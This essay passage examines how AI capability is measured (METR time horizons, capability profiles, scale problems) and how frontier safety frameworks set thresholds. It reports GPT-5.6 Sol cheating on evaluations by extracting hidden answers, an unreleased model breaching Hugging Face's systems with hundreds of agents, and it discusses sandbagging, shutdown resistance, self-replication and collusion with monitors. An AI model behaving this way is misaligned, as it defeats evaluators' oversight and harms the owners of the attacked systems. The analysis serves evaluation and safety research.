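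Ranking AI systems does not require realism either. A decathlon has a winner because officials have agreed how many points each performance is worth, and nobody has to believe in a single athletic ability. Oldenburg and colleagues treat ARC-AGI as a realist test because it combines all results into one score, even though its creator, Chollet, rejects a universal scale.

### Profiles instead of one score

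A tester can also report each ability separately. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou et al., 2025) introduced a method called ADeLe (annotated demand levels), which rates each test question on 18 scales, such as how much reasoning or specialised knowledge it demands. A model's ability on a scale is roughly the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time.

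Suppose two models both answer 60% of a mixed test correctly, but one mostly fails questions that require specialised knowledge and the other mostly fails those that require long reasoning. Someone who knew only their totals would expect them to do equally well on a law exam, but might not after seeing their profiles. Zhou and colleagues tested the method on 15 language models and 63 tasks. It predicted a model's success on individual questions better than methods that used only the text of the questions, especially for unfamiliar kinds of task. By Carnap's test of fruitfulness, this is a good reason to keep the scales separate.

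*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) defines artificial general intelligence as matching the range and skill of a well-educated adult. It measures how far AI is from this with a profile of ten areas, including mathematics, visual processing and several kinds of memory, taken from a leading theory of human cognitive abilities. Each area contributes up to 10% of the total score. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%, but GPT-5 scored 0% for storing new long-term memories.

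The total reintroduces the weighting problem. A system with full marks in nine areas and no ability to form lasting memories would score 90%, but it might be useless in a job that takes a month to learn. The total would hide this weakness, which is visible in the profile. Someone who sees only the profiles can still rank one system above another if it scores at least as high in every area and higher in at least one. Otherwise, that person has to say which abilities matter more.

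### Hours instead of points

Another approach is to measure capability in a unit that people already understand, human working time. The non-profit METR tests models on tasks in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity, and estimates how long each task takes a skilled person. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it has a 50% chance of completing. A model with a 12-hour horizon may finish in minutes a task that takes a person 12 hours.

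Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, give the formula METR uses:

P(success) = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's horizon, and β measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose h is 4 hours, β is 1 and the logarithm is base 2. The model then completes 88% of 1-hour tasks, 73% of 2-hour tasks, 50% of 4-hour tasks and 27% of 8-hour tasks.

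The journalist Timothy Lee (2026) lists rounded horizons for five models in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. The last two columns of the table show each increase calculated in two ways.

| Model | 50% time horizon | Increase in minutes | Increase in doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 30 seconds | | |
| GPT-4 | 4 minutes | 3.5 | 3.0 |
| o1 | 40 minutes | 36 | 3.3 |
| GPT-5 | 3 hours | 140 | 2.2 |
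| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | 540 | 2.0 |

Each increase is far larger than the last when measured in minutes, but the increases are similar in size when measured in doublings. The models also came out at uneven intervals, with 21 months between GPT-4 and o1 but only 6 between GPT-5 and Opus 4.6. From the first period to the second, the average pace of improvement rose about fiftyfold in minutes per month, but only about twofold in doublings per month.

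### Is any of these an interval scale?

We can say how much faster capability is growing only if we measure it on an interval scale, where equal differences in number mean equal differences in capability. One critic argued in August 2026 that no measure of AI capability has this property. A test may show that one person is better at mathematics than another, but scoring 6 out of 10 doesn't make someone 50% better than a person who scored 4. The score has to reflect what the test measures, which in turn has to reflect the ability we care about. If these links are only approximate, we can still rank people, but we can't measure how far apart they are.

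The critic's best example is the contrast between Epoch's index, which has risen in a nearly straight line, and METR's horizons, which have risen exponentially. But the two formulas are nearly the same, with log h taking the place of capability and log t the place of difficulty, so a straight line on Epoch's scale becomes an exponential curve in METR's horizons. On METR's tasks, each extra 6% of the total score roughly doubles a model's horizon.

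METR estimated a time horizon of 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Opus 4.6. If capability were proportional to the horizon itself, this 426-minute increase would be a greater advance than all previous progress in AI combined, which seems odd. Measured in doublings, the increase is about 1.3, compared with more than eight from 1 minute to 293 minutes.

The exponential growth might also arise because the time a person needs seems to rise very steeply with a task's difficulty. Less able people may also take several times as long over the same task. METR found that its own engineers were about ten times as fast as other testers on some tasks drawn from METR's code. The length of a "two-hour task" therefore depends partly on who does it.

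One reply is that being able to do longer tasks is valuable in itself, because employers pay for labour by the hour. This is a good reason to report horizons in hours, but a longer horizon doesn't translate directly into more value. Horizons rose from about one hour to about five in 2025 and 2026, while METR's studies of programmers went from finding that AI slowed them down by around 20% to finding, with many reservations, that it sped them up by around 20%.

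Another reply is that a scale can be useful for forecasting even if its intervals have no deeper meaning. If horizons have doubled at a steady rate for years, forecasters can use the trend to predict when a model will complete a 40-hour task half the time. This prediction is about a particular kind of task, so it can be tested without a theory of capability.

### Does progress follow an exponential or an S-curve?

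Even for forecasting, several curves may fit the same data. Ge and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve to METR's horizons for 15 leading models, the newest of them from November 2025. Its inflection point, where growth begins to slow, was 6 June 2025. The curve's average squared error was about 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential curve, but the comparison isn't fair. Ge and colleagues fitted their curve to the horizons themselves, which makes the largest values count most, while METR fitted its curve to the logarithms of the horizons.

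They also proposed that a model's horizon is roughly the product of its basic ability and its skill at reasoning, each of which follows its own S-curve. As one levels off, the other can keep the horizon growing, and that growth may look exponential for years. They estimated inflection points of November 2024 for basic ability and June 2026 for reasoning. If that is right, exponential growth would end unless developers found another advance of similar size. They said the data allowed for a plateau but didn't claim to have shown that one was coming.

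Later results count against their simpler curve. Such an S-curve levels off at twice its height at the inflection point. GPT-5, released two months after their inflection point, had a horizon of about 3 hours, so the curve should level off near 6 hours or below. Opus 4.6 reached an estimated 12 hours in February 2026. Timothy Lee reports that METR's David Rein warned, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it". The confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, so its result is not conclusive.

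The choice of tasks also affects the trend. In January, METR (2026) increased its number of tasks of 8 hours or more from 14 to 31, changed some others and moved to different testing software. Its estimated time horizons for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. GPT-5's horizon relative to theirs therefore grew by factors of 2.4 and 3.6, although none of the models had changed. The estimated doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. GPT-5 remained well ahead, so the order of these models was more reliable than the distance between them.

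### Can we tell when progress speeds up?

A sudden change of pace is easier to detect than a gradual one. Suppose that a smooth, increasing function f converts index points C into some truer measure of capability. By the chain rule,

rate of change of f(C) = f′(C) × rate of change of C

C is almost the same just before and just after a sudden change in growth, so f′(C) is too, and it cancels when we divide one rate by the other. If growth on the index suddenly doubled, growth on the truer measure would also double at that moment, provided f′(C) isn't zero. Over a longer period, C changes and the factors no longer cancel.

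This matters for a finding that METR published on 5 November 2026, after an 11-week investigation at Anthropic. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR concluded that Anthropic had made about two years' worth of progress in one.

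The confidence interval covers uncertainty about the scores, but not about whether a point near the top of the scale represents as much capability as one lower down. If points at the top represented half as much, gaining 1.9 times as many points per year would mean almost no acceleration. The figure therefore depends on the scale, although there is no particular reason to think that points at the top do represent less, and METR had other evidence, including interviews with staff and data about training. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR also cautioned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the real improvement, and that the earlier growth may have been unusually slow. METR's own range for the acceleration was 1.3 to 3 times.

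A sudden change can also come from the tests. METR's shortest tasks are single steps in software work, whereas most of the longer ones combine many steps. If a model must get 20 steps right to complete a task, raising its success rate per step from 90% to 95% raises its success rate on the task from 12% to 36%. Scores may therefore rise faster once models move from the short tasks to the long ones, even if the underlying improvement is steady. Leading models reached this point around 2024, when their progress seemed to accelerate. Epoch's index shows a similar acceleration, but many new reasoning benchmarks appeared around the same time. The two measures may therefore share a distortion and can't be treated as fully independent evidence.

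Mercury and alcohol expand slightly differently as they warm, so early thermometers made with them disagreed about the size of some temperature differences. Physicists eventually developed a theory of temperature that didn't depend on either liquid. A theory of intelligence might one day provide a similarly independent measure of AI capability, but the proposals so far, from Legg and Hutter's to Chollet's, depend on arbitrary choices.

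### When a model cheats

Time horizons also depend on what counts as completing a task. In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same basic agent software. METR defines cheating as improving a score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, it included code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests.

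| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Outside the reliable range |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement of what Sol can do. It usually counts cheating as failure. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* (2026) points out that this puts Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. Counting cheating as success would give Sol a time horizon of nearly seven working weeks and put it far ahead of both. How cheating is counted therefore changes the order of the models as well as the gaps between them.

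Suppose a model tries ten 8-hour tasks. It solves three honestly, fails three and cheats on four. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if we discard the attempts where it cheated (three out of six), and 70% if cheating counts as success. Judged on these tasks alone, its horizon would be below 8 hours, exactly 8 hours or above 8 hours, respectively.

The tester wants the model to solve the task within the rules, but the automatic scorer rewards whatever passes its checks. A model that reads the hidden answer can therefore score well without doing what the tester wanted. If the scorer's marks were the reward in Legg and Hutter's formula, cheating would raise the model's intelligence score. Cheating might also take considerable skill, since finding a flaw in a test environment can be harder than solving the task.

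Counting cheating as failure can underestimate what the model could do honestly, because it might have solved some of those tasks if it had tried. Counting it as success mixes skill at software with skill at finding loopholes. Discarding the attempts could leave an easier set of tasks, because the model may cheat most on the ones it finds hardest. Discarding Sol's cheating attempts left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks.

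These results combine capability with propensity to cheat. METR notes that the wording of instructions can also affect how often a model cheats, so two testers could get different horizons for the same model with different prompts. Reporting how often the model succeeds within the rules and how often it breaks them would be more informative. Even then, the success rate would not show what the model could have done on the tasks where it cheated. METR relied partly on other benchmark results and the long-term trend when it judged that Sol was not far beyond the best existing models.

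### Tasks that are harder to score

The tasks with the clearest scores may not be the ones that matter most. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that METR's tasks are unrealistic and that its estimates of how long humans take come from a small, biased sample. METR had already acknowledged that its tasks differ from ordinary work in several ways. For instance, a computer can score all of them, and none involves working or competing with other agents. A model could therefore do very well on these tasks and still work badly with others.

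Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data from inside OpenAI and Google show much shorter time horizons in real research work than the forecasts based on METR's chart. OpenAI's internal horizon at an 80% success rate also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than those forecasts implied. This evidence is useful because the work is real, but employees choose which tasks to give a model. They may give it harder ones as it improves, which would make its progress look slower than it is.

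METR has begun to test a wider range of work. For its September evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) used five tasks, including training a small language model quickly on a limited budget and assessing conceptual arguments. It chose the tasks to investigate a particular concern, that the model might dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) is METR's latest update, published on 20 November. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but models did worse on tasks that required judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, its staff didn't consider any of the designs useful. Models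 were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

These results suggest that models and researchers are in the same position as X and Y. A model may write code faster than any METR employee and still be unable to design a test that METR employees would want to use. Whether the model or the employee is more capable overall depends on how much each kind of work counts, and testing models on longer coding tasks won't determine that.

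## What would a broader definition change in AI safety frameworks?

AI companies can decide how carefully to guard a model without settling whether it is more capable overall than an employee. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares twelve companies' safety frameworks, which explain what dangers each company tests for and what it will do about the results. The frameworks include capability thresholds, levels of ability in a named field at which the company requires stronger safeguards. A broader definition of intelligence would matter here only if it changed a threshold, a test or a safeguard.

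### Named abilities and named harms

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three fields and sets two thresholds in each, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has thresholds in two of the same fields.

| | OpenAI: High | OpenAI: Critical | Anthropic |
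|---|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Helps a novice create a known threat | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat from start to finish without human help | Significantly helps people with basic training to make and use weapons, or replaces the rare experts needed to develop new ones |
| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of valuable flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or invents and carries out new kinds of attack | No separate threshold |
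| AI research | Is worth as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant | Fully automates AI research | Replaces all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost, or doubles the pace of AI progress |

OpenAI chose which fields to track based on the harm that could follow. The harm must be severe, which OpenAI defines as killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or doing hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. There must also be a plausible route to that harm and a way to measure how close a model is to causing it. The danger must be new, and the harm must be immediate or impossible to repair. OpenAI once tracked persuasion too, but removed it because it didn't fit these criteria. Persuading people takes intelligence on almost any definition, so OpenAI's choice of fields clearly didn't depend on how it defined intelligence.

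A tester doesn't need a definition of intelligence to check most of these thresholds either. OpenAI compares the help a model gives novices with the tools available in 2021, so the tester has to measure how much the model helps beyond those tools. Suppose 100 people with basic training use 2021 tools to plan a harmless stand-in for a dangerous experiment, and 4 produce a workable plan. If 30 of another 100 succeed with the model, it makes a large difference, whether it worked out its advice or repeated it from a textbook.

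Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also relies on capability levels. According to *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3 for AI Risks*, the previous version covered weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, AI research and misalignment, where a model's aims conflict with what people want from it. Google DeepMind therefore plans for manipulation in its framework, while OpenAI deals with persuasion outside its own. A definition of intelligence wouldn't settle their disagreement about which harms belong in a framework.

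### A threshold that needs a general measure

Anthropic's threshold for AI research is an exception, because part of it refers to AI progress as a whole. Anthropic would consider progress in "AI aggregate capabilities" a "dramatic acceleration" if it became twice as fast as Anthropic would otherwise expect, and twice the fastest sustained pace it had seen without significant help from AI. It must also be plausible that automation caused much of the doubling. Anthropic (2026) explained in April that it meant the pace of progress in capabilities, not the productivity of its researchers. Progress may not double when researchers get twice as much done, because they may still have to wait for experiments to run.

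"Twice as fast" means achieving in one year what would normally take two. In Anthropic's example, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each triple in a normal year, for a combined gain of 9 times. Two normal years would multiply the total by 9 twice, so the threshold would be a gain of about 81 times in one year.

This wording avoids part of the problem of finding an interval scale. A researcher only has to judge whether this year's model is as good as the one two normal years would have produced. But nobody can observe those two normal years, so the researcher has to extend the old trend. Suppose an index stands at 140 and has been rising by 10 points a year. If it would have kept rising at that rate, it has to reach 160 within a year to count as doubling. If normal progress would have slowed to 6 points in the second year, 156 is enough.

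METR's estimate for Anthropic is 1.9 times the earlier pace, which is close enough to 2 that whether the pace has doubled depends on such assumptions. A better theory of general capability would therefore be immediately useful here.

### Where the rational agent comes in

The rational-agent account has more influence on how companies plan for losing control of a model. OpenAI lists several "research categories", which are dangers that don't yet meet its criteria for a full threshold. One is autonomous replication and adaptation, in which a model survives, copies itself, resists shutdown and acquires resources. These behaviours resemble Bostrom's convergent instrumental goals. Another category is sandbagging, in which a model performs differently in tests than in real conditions, for example by hiding what it can do.

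OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. The framework has three tiers for loss of control, based on how independently a model can work, how well it can deceive, and whether it could act without permission. A model in the lowest tier deceives only in narrow situations where the tester strongly prompts it to. A model in the middle tier can reliably avoid detection, even when monitors read its reasoning. A model in the highest tier can also gather resources while people try to stop it. OpenAI describes most of this scheme as exploratory.

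Google DeepMind took a similar approach. In a post that AI for Less Suffering quotes, the company described earlier misalignment levels based on "instrumental reasoning", or reasoning about means to an end.

A tester who looks for a hidden goal usually assumes that the model has an aim that lasts from the test into real use, can tell when it is being tested, and chooses its behaviour accordingly. These assumptions describe a rational agent, but they require much less than expected-utility maximisation. Thornley's agent, which can't rank the egg against the album, could hide its abilities as well as a perfect maximiser. So the weakness of the coherence arguments is no reason to stop testing for hidden goals. But a model may also do badly in a test because the test files are laid out in an unfamiliar way, and a tester who expects scheming could mistake this for deception.

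### The case for keeping the narrow notion

Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018), in *AGI Safety Literature Review*, argue that universal intelligence "measures what matters for control". The more intelligent an agent is by this measure, the more control it has over the parts of the world that its goals concern. If two agents with very different scores want incompatible things in the same environment, the more intelligent one will usually get its way. Machines that scored much higher than people and whose goals conflicted with ours would therefore probably achieve them at our expense.

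The narrow notion connects a score directly with a harm, which is a good reason to keep it by Carnap's test of fruitfulness. Scores under the broader definitions don't predict harm as directly, because an efficient learner may never have learned anything useful in a conflict, and a wise machine may lose to a ruthless one.

The prediction is weaker when the scores are close. In the three-environment case, agent A scored slightly higher than B on the first reference machine, but B received four times as much reward in two of the environments and would be more likely to win if they competed in one of those. Everitt and colleagues allow for this by comparing only agents whose scores differ significantly. Even a large difference may not matter if the more intelligent agent can do very little. A brilliant program on an isolated computer, for example, has almost no control over anything outside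 that computer.

### Intelligence, affordances and goal-directedness

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) describe agency as depending on three separate factors: intelligence, affordances (the actions open to a system) and goal-directedness. In their view, the greatest danger comes from combining high intelligence with the other two.

We can't use intelligence alone to rank systems by the risk of losing control of them. Suppose a company has a model that only answers questions, and also uses the same model to work towards a goal for weeks with the ability to change files on the company's servers. The model is equally intelligent in both uses, but far more dangerous in the second. Even a somewhat less intelligent model in the second use could be more dangerous than a very intelligent one that only answers questions. If one system is higher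 on all three pillars, we can reasonably call it more dangerous. Otherwise, we have to decide how much each pillar counts.

Developers can also limit each pillar. Bengio and colleagues suggest restricting a system's knowledge to one field, narrowing the actions it can take, or reducing how far ahead it can plan. They also propose building a "Scientist AI", trained to explain the world and estimate probabilities without pursuing goals in it. Before another system acted, the Scientist AI would estimate the chance of harm and block the action if the risk was too high. They expect the Scientist AI to become safer and more accurate with more computing power, but their paper was a research plan and did not test this.

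A forecast can influence events, as when a prediction about an election affects how people vote. Bengio and colleagues propose that the Scientist AI make forecasts about an imaginary world in which it doesn't exist. This might stop it from steering events through its predictions, but it wouldn't stop a person from using an accurate answer to make a weapon. Thresholds for misuse therefore still have to measure ability, even for a system with no goals.

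Companies also face commercial pressure to turn such a system into an agent. Everitt and colleagues describe a similar debate about "tool AI", which helps with specialised tasks and has no goals of its own. The engineer Eric Drexler argued that highly capable AI need not be an agent. Bostrom and the writer Gwern Branwen replied that companies would find it hard to resist giving their tools more general abilities, because AI becomes more useful as people hand over more tasks to it.

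Current frameworks already use something like the three pillars for loss of control. Anthropic has a threshold for models that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have as little as "moderate capacity" for goal-directed work and deception. OpenAI would accept several kinds of argument that a misaligned model is safe, such as that it can't do harmful tasks by itself, lacks the necessary permissions, or reliably follows instructions that rule out the harm. But someone has to notice the risk first. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that cybersecurity is the only field in which crossing a threshold triggers safeguards against misalignment.

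### Stating the budget and allowing for practice

The theory of bounded optimality suggests a simple change, which is to report every result with the time and computing power behind it. Suppose two models try a set of hacking tasks. Model A has a 5% chance of success on each attempt at any task, while model B always solves 20% of the tasks and never solves the rest. With one attempt per task, B is ahead by 20% to 5%. With 50 independent attempts, A solves about 92% of the tasks, because

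1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.92

and B still solves only 20%. An attacker who can tell whether a break-in has worked will keep trying, so A is the more dangerous model in those hands.

To estimate the most an attacker could achieve, OpenAI tests its models with the most powerful settings and the best available supporting software. It still treats each result as a lower bound, since people may later find better methods. Anthropic admitted in 2024 that some of its tests had left out basic techniques, such as taking the best of several attempts. ARC Prize publishes the cost of each run alongside the score.

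Testing at several budgets would also show whether extra thinking helps. Everitt and colleagues cite the computer scientist Toby Walsh's argument that a dog would never beat a decent human at chess, however fast it thought. If a model's results stop improving as its budget grows, faster computers may not make it more dangerous.

The extra computing is modest for a developer that already runs the largest test. Budgets of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 units add up to 63, about twice the largest alone. These tests would help identify what a patient criminal could do, but not what a government could do with a thousand times as much computing power.

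If intelligence is defined in terms of learning, developers have a reason to test a model again after it has had time to practise. Suppose the threshold on a cybersecurity test is 80. A model scores 60 today and gains 5 points for every week it works in the field with a lasting memory. It would reach the threshold in four weeks, long before a follow-up test scheduled six months after the first. Developers could use its rate of improvement to decide how soon to repeat the test.

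An early version of Anthropic's policy included a margin for growth between tests, called a "6x scaling buffer". Anthropic later conceded that its methods couldn't predict such margins with confidence and that it had relied on rough estimates. OpenAI suggests fine-tuning a model before testing it if the company plans to release the parameters, since outsiders could then train the model further. OpenAI also tests again when it adds significant features, but a model with memory might keep learning long after its developers switched that feature on.

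Practice tests take weeks. They could also make a model better at something dangerous, so testers would need secure computers and harmless substitutes for the real task. Testers should also repeat the behaviour tests, because Minai expects an agent's values to change as it learns. Practice tests would catch a fast learner that is still below a threshold, but not a skill that developers add in the next round of training.

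### Recording what a system does instead of the task

An ordinary test scores a model only on the assigned task, so it misses skill the model uses on something else. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that an unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic then found evidence that its own models had broken into real systems during tests. A model that does this may fail the assigned task, even though the break-in is strong evidence of hacking skill.

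Testers could record everything an agent gains during a run, including passwords, files, computing power and access to other machines, whether or not it completes the task. METR does part of this when it reports how often models cheat, and research on empowerment offers a way to measure an agent's influence without knowing its goal. The records would be long, and people would have to decide how to weigh a stolen password against ten hours of computing time. The records would help catch a capable agent pursuing the wrong goal, but not one that does nothing suspicious while anyone is watching.

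If OpenAI can't find a way to make a model that hides its abilities perform properly, it may use a cautious upper estimate of what the model could do. For example, if a model scored a suspicious 40% on a test but other evidence suggested that it could reach 70%, OpenAI could plan its safeguards for 70%.

### Testing a group as one system

As with markets and libraries, it matters what we count as a single system when AI agents work together. Bengio and colleagues point out that many copies of an AI can run in parallel and communicate very quickly. Everitt and colleagues warn that shutting down an agent may not stop other agents it created to help it. They also mention that a collection of specialised tools could behave like an agent, even though none of the tools is one.

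METR investigated the Hugging Face breach in August 2026 and reported that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR studied the agents after the breach, but a framework could require developers to test groups of agents before deployment, with the same tools and means of communication they will have in use.

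A developer can't test every possible group. Ten different agents can form 1,013 groups of two or more, and each group could divide the work in different ways. The practical choice is to test the arrangements the developer plans to use, along with a few in which the agents have more contact than intended. These tests could catch a group that breaks an attack into harmless-looking steps, but they would miss agents from different companies that first meet on the internet. Testers should also include any model that monitors the others, because OpenAI lists collusion with monitors among the ways a model could undermine its safeguards.

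### Treating inconsistent failure as a risk of accidents

OpenAI plans safeguards against malicious users and misaligned models. In Hägele and colleagues' study, some models failed unpredictably on long tasks, and such failures may involve neither a malicious user nor a misaligned model. For example, a model could delete a hospital's records without anyone wanting it to. A framework could treat such accidents as a separate danger and require developers to report how often serious failures occur over many repeated runs.

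Rare failures are difficult to find because testing for them takes so many runs. If a model fails badly once in every 1,000 runs, there is about a 5% chance that 3,000 test runs will contain no bad failure. At that failure rate, a model that did a million tasks a day would fail badly about 1,000 times a day. Hägele and colleagues made 30 or more attempts per question, which was enough to study the pattern of common errors but far too few to find rare ones.

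Their measure, error-incoherence, can still help developers choose a safeguard. Suppose a model makes a particular mistake once in 1,000 attempts, and the developer has a second copy check its work. If the two copies fail independently, both will make the mistake only once in a million attempts. But if the mistake comes from a misconception they share, they will usually make it together, and the second copy will add little protection. Repeated tests would catch failures that vary from one attempt to the next, but they could miss a model that behaves well until a rare event triggers bad behaviour.

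### Scoring judgement apart from ability

Chang's proposal to separate wisdom from intelligence would give each model two scores. For his file-cleaning agent, one score would record whether it could do the work, and the other whether it left alone the files nobody wanted changed.

Companies already do some of this. Anthropic describes its models' capabilities and propensities in its risk reports, and it plans systematic studies of how its models behave. OpenAI tests for dangerous abilities on versions of a model that almost never refuse for safety reasons, so that refusals don't hide what the model could do for an attacker who got past them.

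Scoring judgement requires people to agree about what the model should have done. Testers could begin with cases where almost everyone agrees, such as whether to delete another person's only copy of a file, but these would leave out many of the hardest decisions. The score would identify a capable but reckless agent, but not one that knows how a careful agent behaves and acts that way only in tests.

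### How the notions compare

| Notion | What it measures | Can it rank systems? | Can developers test it today? | Use for safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal intelligence | Reward across all computable environments | Yes, but the order depends on the reference machine | Only roughly | Suggests who would win a conflict over goals |
| Bounded optimality | How well a program uses a given machine and time limit | Yes, for one machine and budget | Partly, by comparing results at set budgets | Shows what a patient attacker could achieve |
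| Skill-acquisition efficiency | Skill gained from given experience and prior knowledge | Yes, for a chosen set of tasks | Partly | Warns that a system may soon cross a threshold |
| Goal-free measures | Influence, resources or success at search | Only for systems that start in similar positions | Partly | Reveal skill that a system uses on the wrong goal |
| Collective intelligence | What a group achieves together | One arrangement at a time | Yes, for a few arrangements | Reveals harm that no single agent would cause |
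| Error-incoherence | How much of the error varies between runs | Not by ability | Yes | Shows whether repeated checks are likely to help |
| Judgement about goals | Whether a system recognises what is worth doing | Only where people agree | Partly | Identifies systems that are capable but reckless |

### Would wider measures blur the thresholds?

Thresholds are useful only if crossing them leads to action, and a broad definition of intelligence could make it easier for a company to argue that it hadn't crossed one. OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out critical cyber capabilities in its Astra model. According to Free Press Journal, it then paused much of its work on Astra until that work could meet a stricter security standard. The Critical threshold refers to specific achievements, such as breaking into well-defended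 systems without human help, so experts could compare it with the test results. If OpenAI had promised to act when a model became "dangerously intelligent", its managers could have released the model while still arguing about what the phrase meant.

Even thresholds for named abilities can be hard to apply. Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that it was becoming harder to rule out that a model had crossed its threshold for AI research, and that doing so required more subjective judgement than it would like. It therefore promised sabotage risk reports for every later model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, without waiting to be sure that the model had crossed the threshold.

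A clear threshold also doesn't guarantee that a company will keep its promise. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic originally committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. The 2026 version drops this unconditional commitment. Anthropic's reason was that if one company paused while others continued, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* adds that Anthropic could always revise its policy. Competition caused this change, and a narrower definition of intelligence would not have prevented it.

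The best reply to the objection is to keep the thresholds tied to named abilities and use the broader measures to decide when to look more closely. OpenAI's existing two-stage testing would suit this. It starts with automated tests and can follow them with "deep dives", which may include laboratory studies and outside experts. A model that learned quickly or did much better with a larger budget could go straight to a deep dive, even if its first scores were low.

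Halting development whenever any new measure gave a warning would cause too many false alarms. If a safe model had a 5% chance of failing each of six independent tests, it would fail at least one about 26% of the time. Further testing is a reasonable response to a warning that is often wrong, but stopping all work is much harder to justify. Anthropic also suggests that earlier or easier-to-measure thresholds could trigger less demanding safeguards, and Google DeepMind (2025) has since added tracked capability levels in some fields.

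Another way to reduce the room for argument is to treat uncertainty as a reason for caution. OpenAI reports in its *Frontier Governance Framework* that it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it couldn't rule this out, even without direct evidence that they had. But companies usually apply such rules to themselves. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* criticises DeepMind's framework for still relying on internal judgement with limited outside accountability. Six extra measures would give a company more results to choose from when it wanted to justify a release, unless it had decided before testing how it would act on each result.
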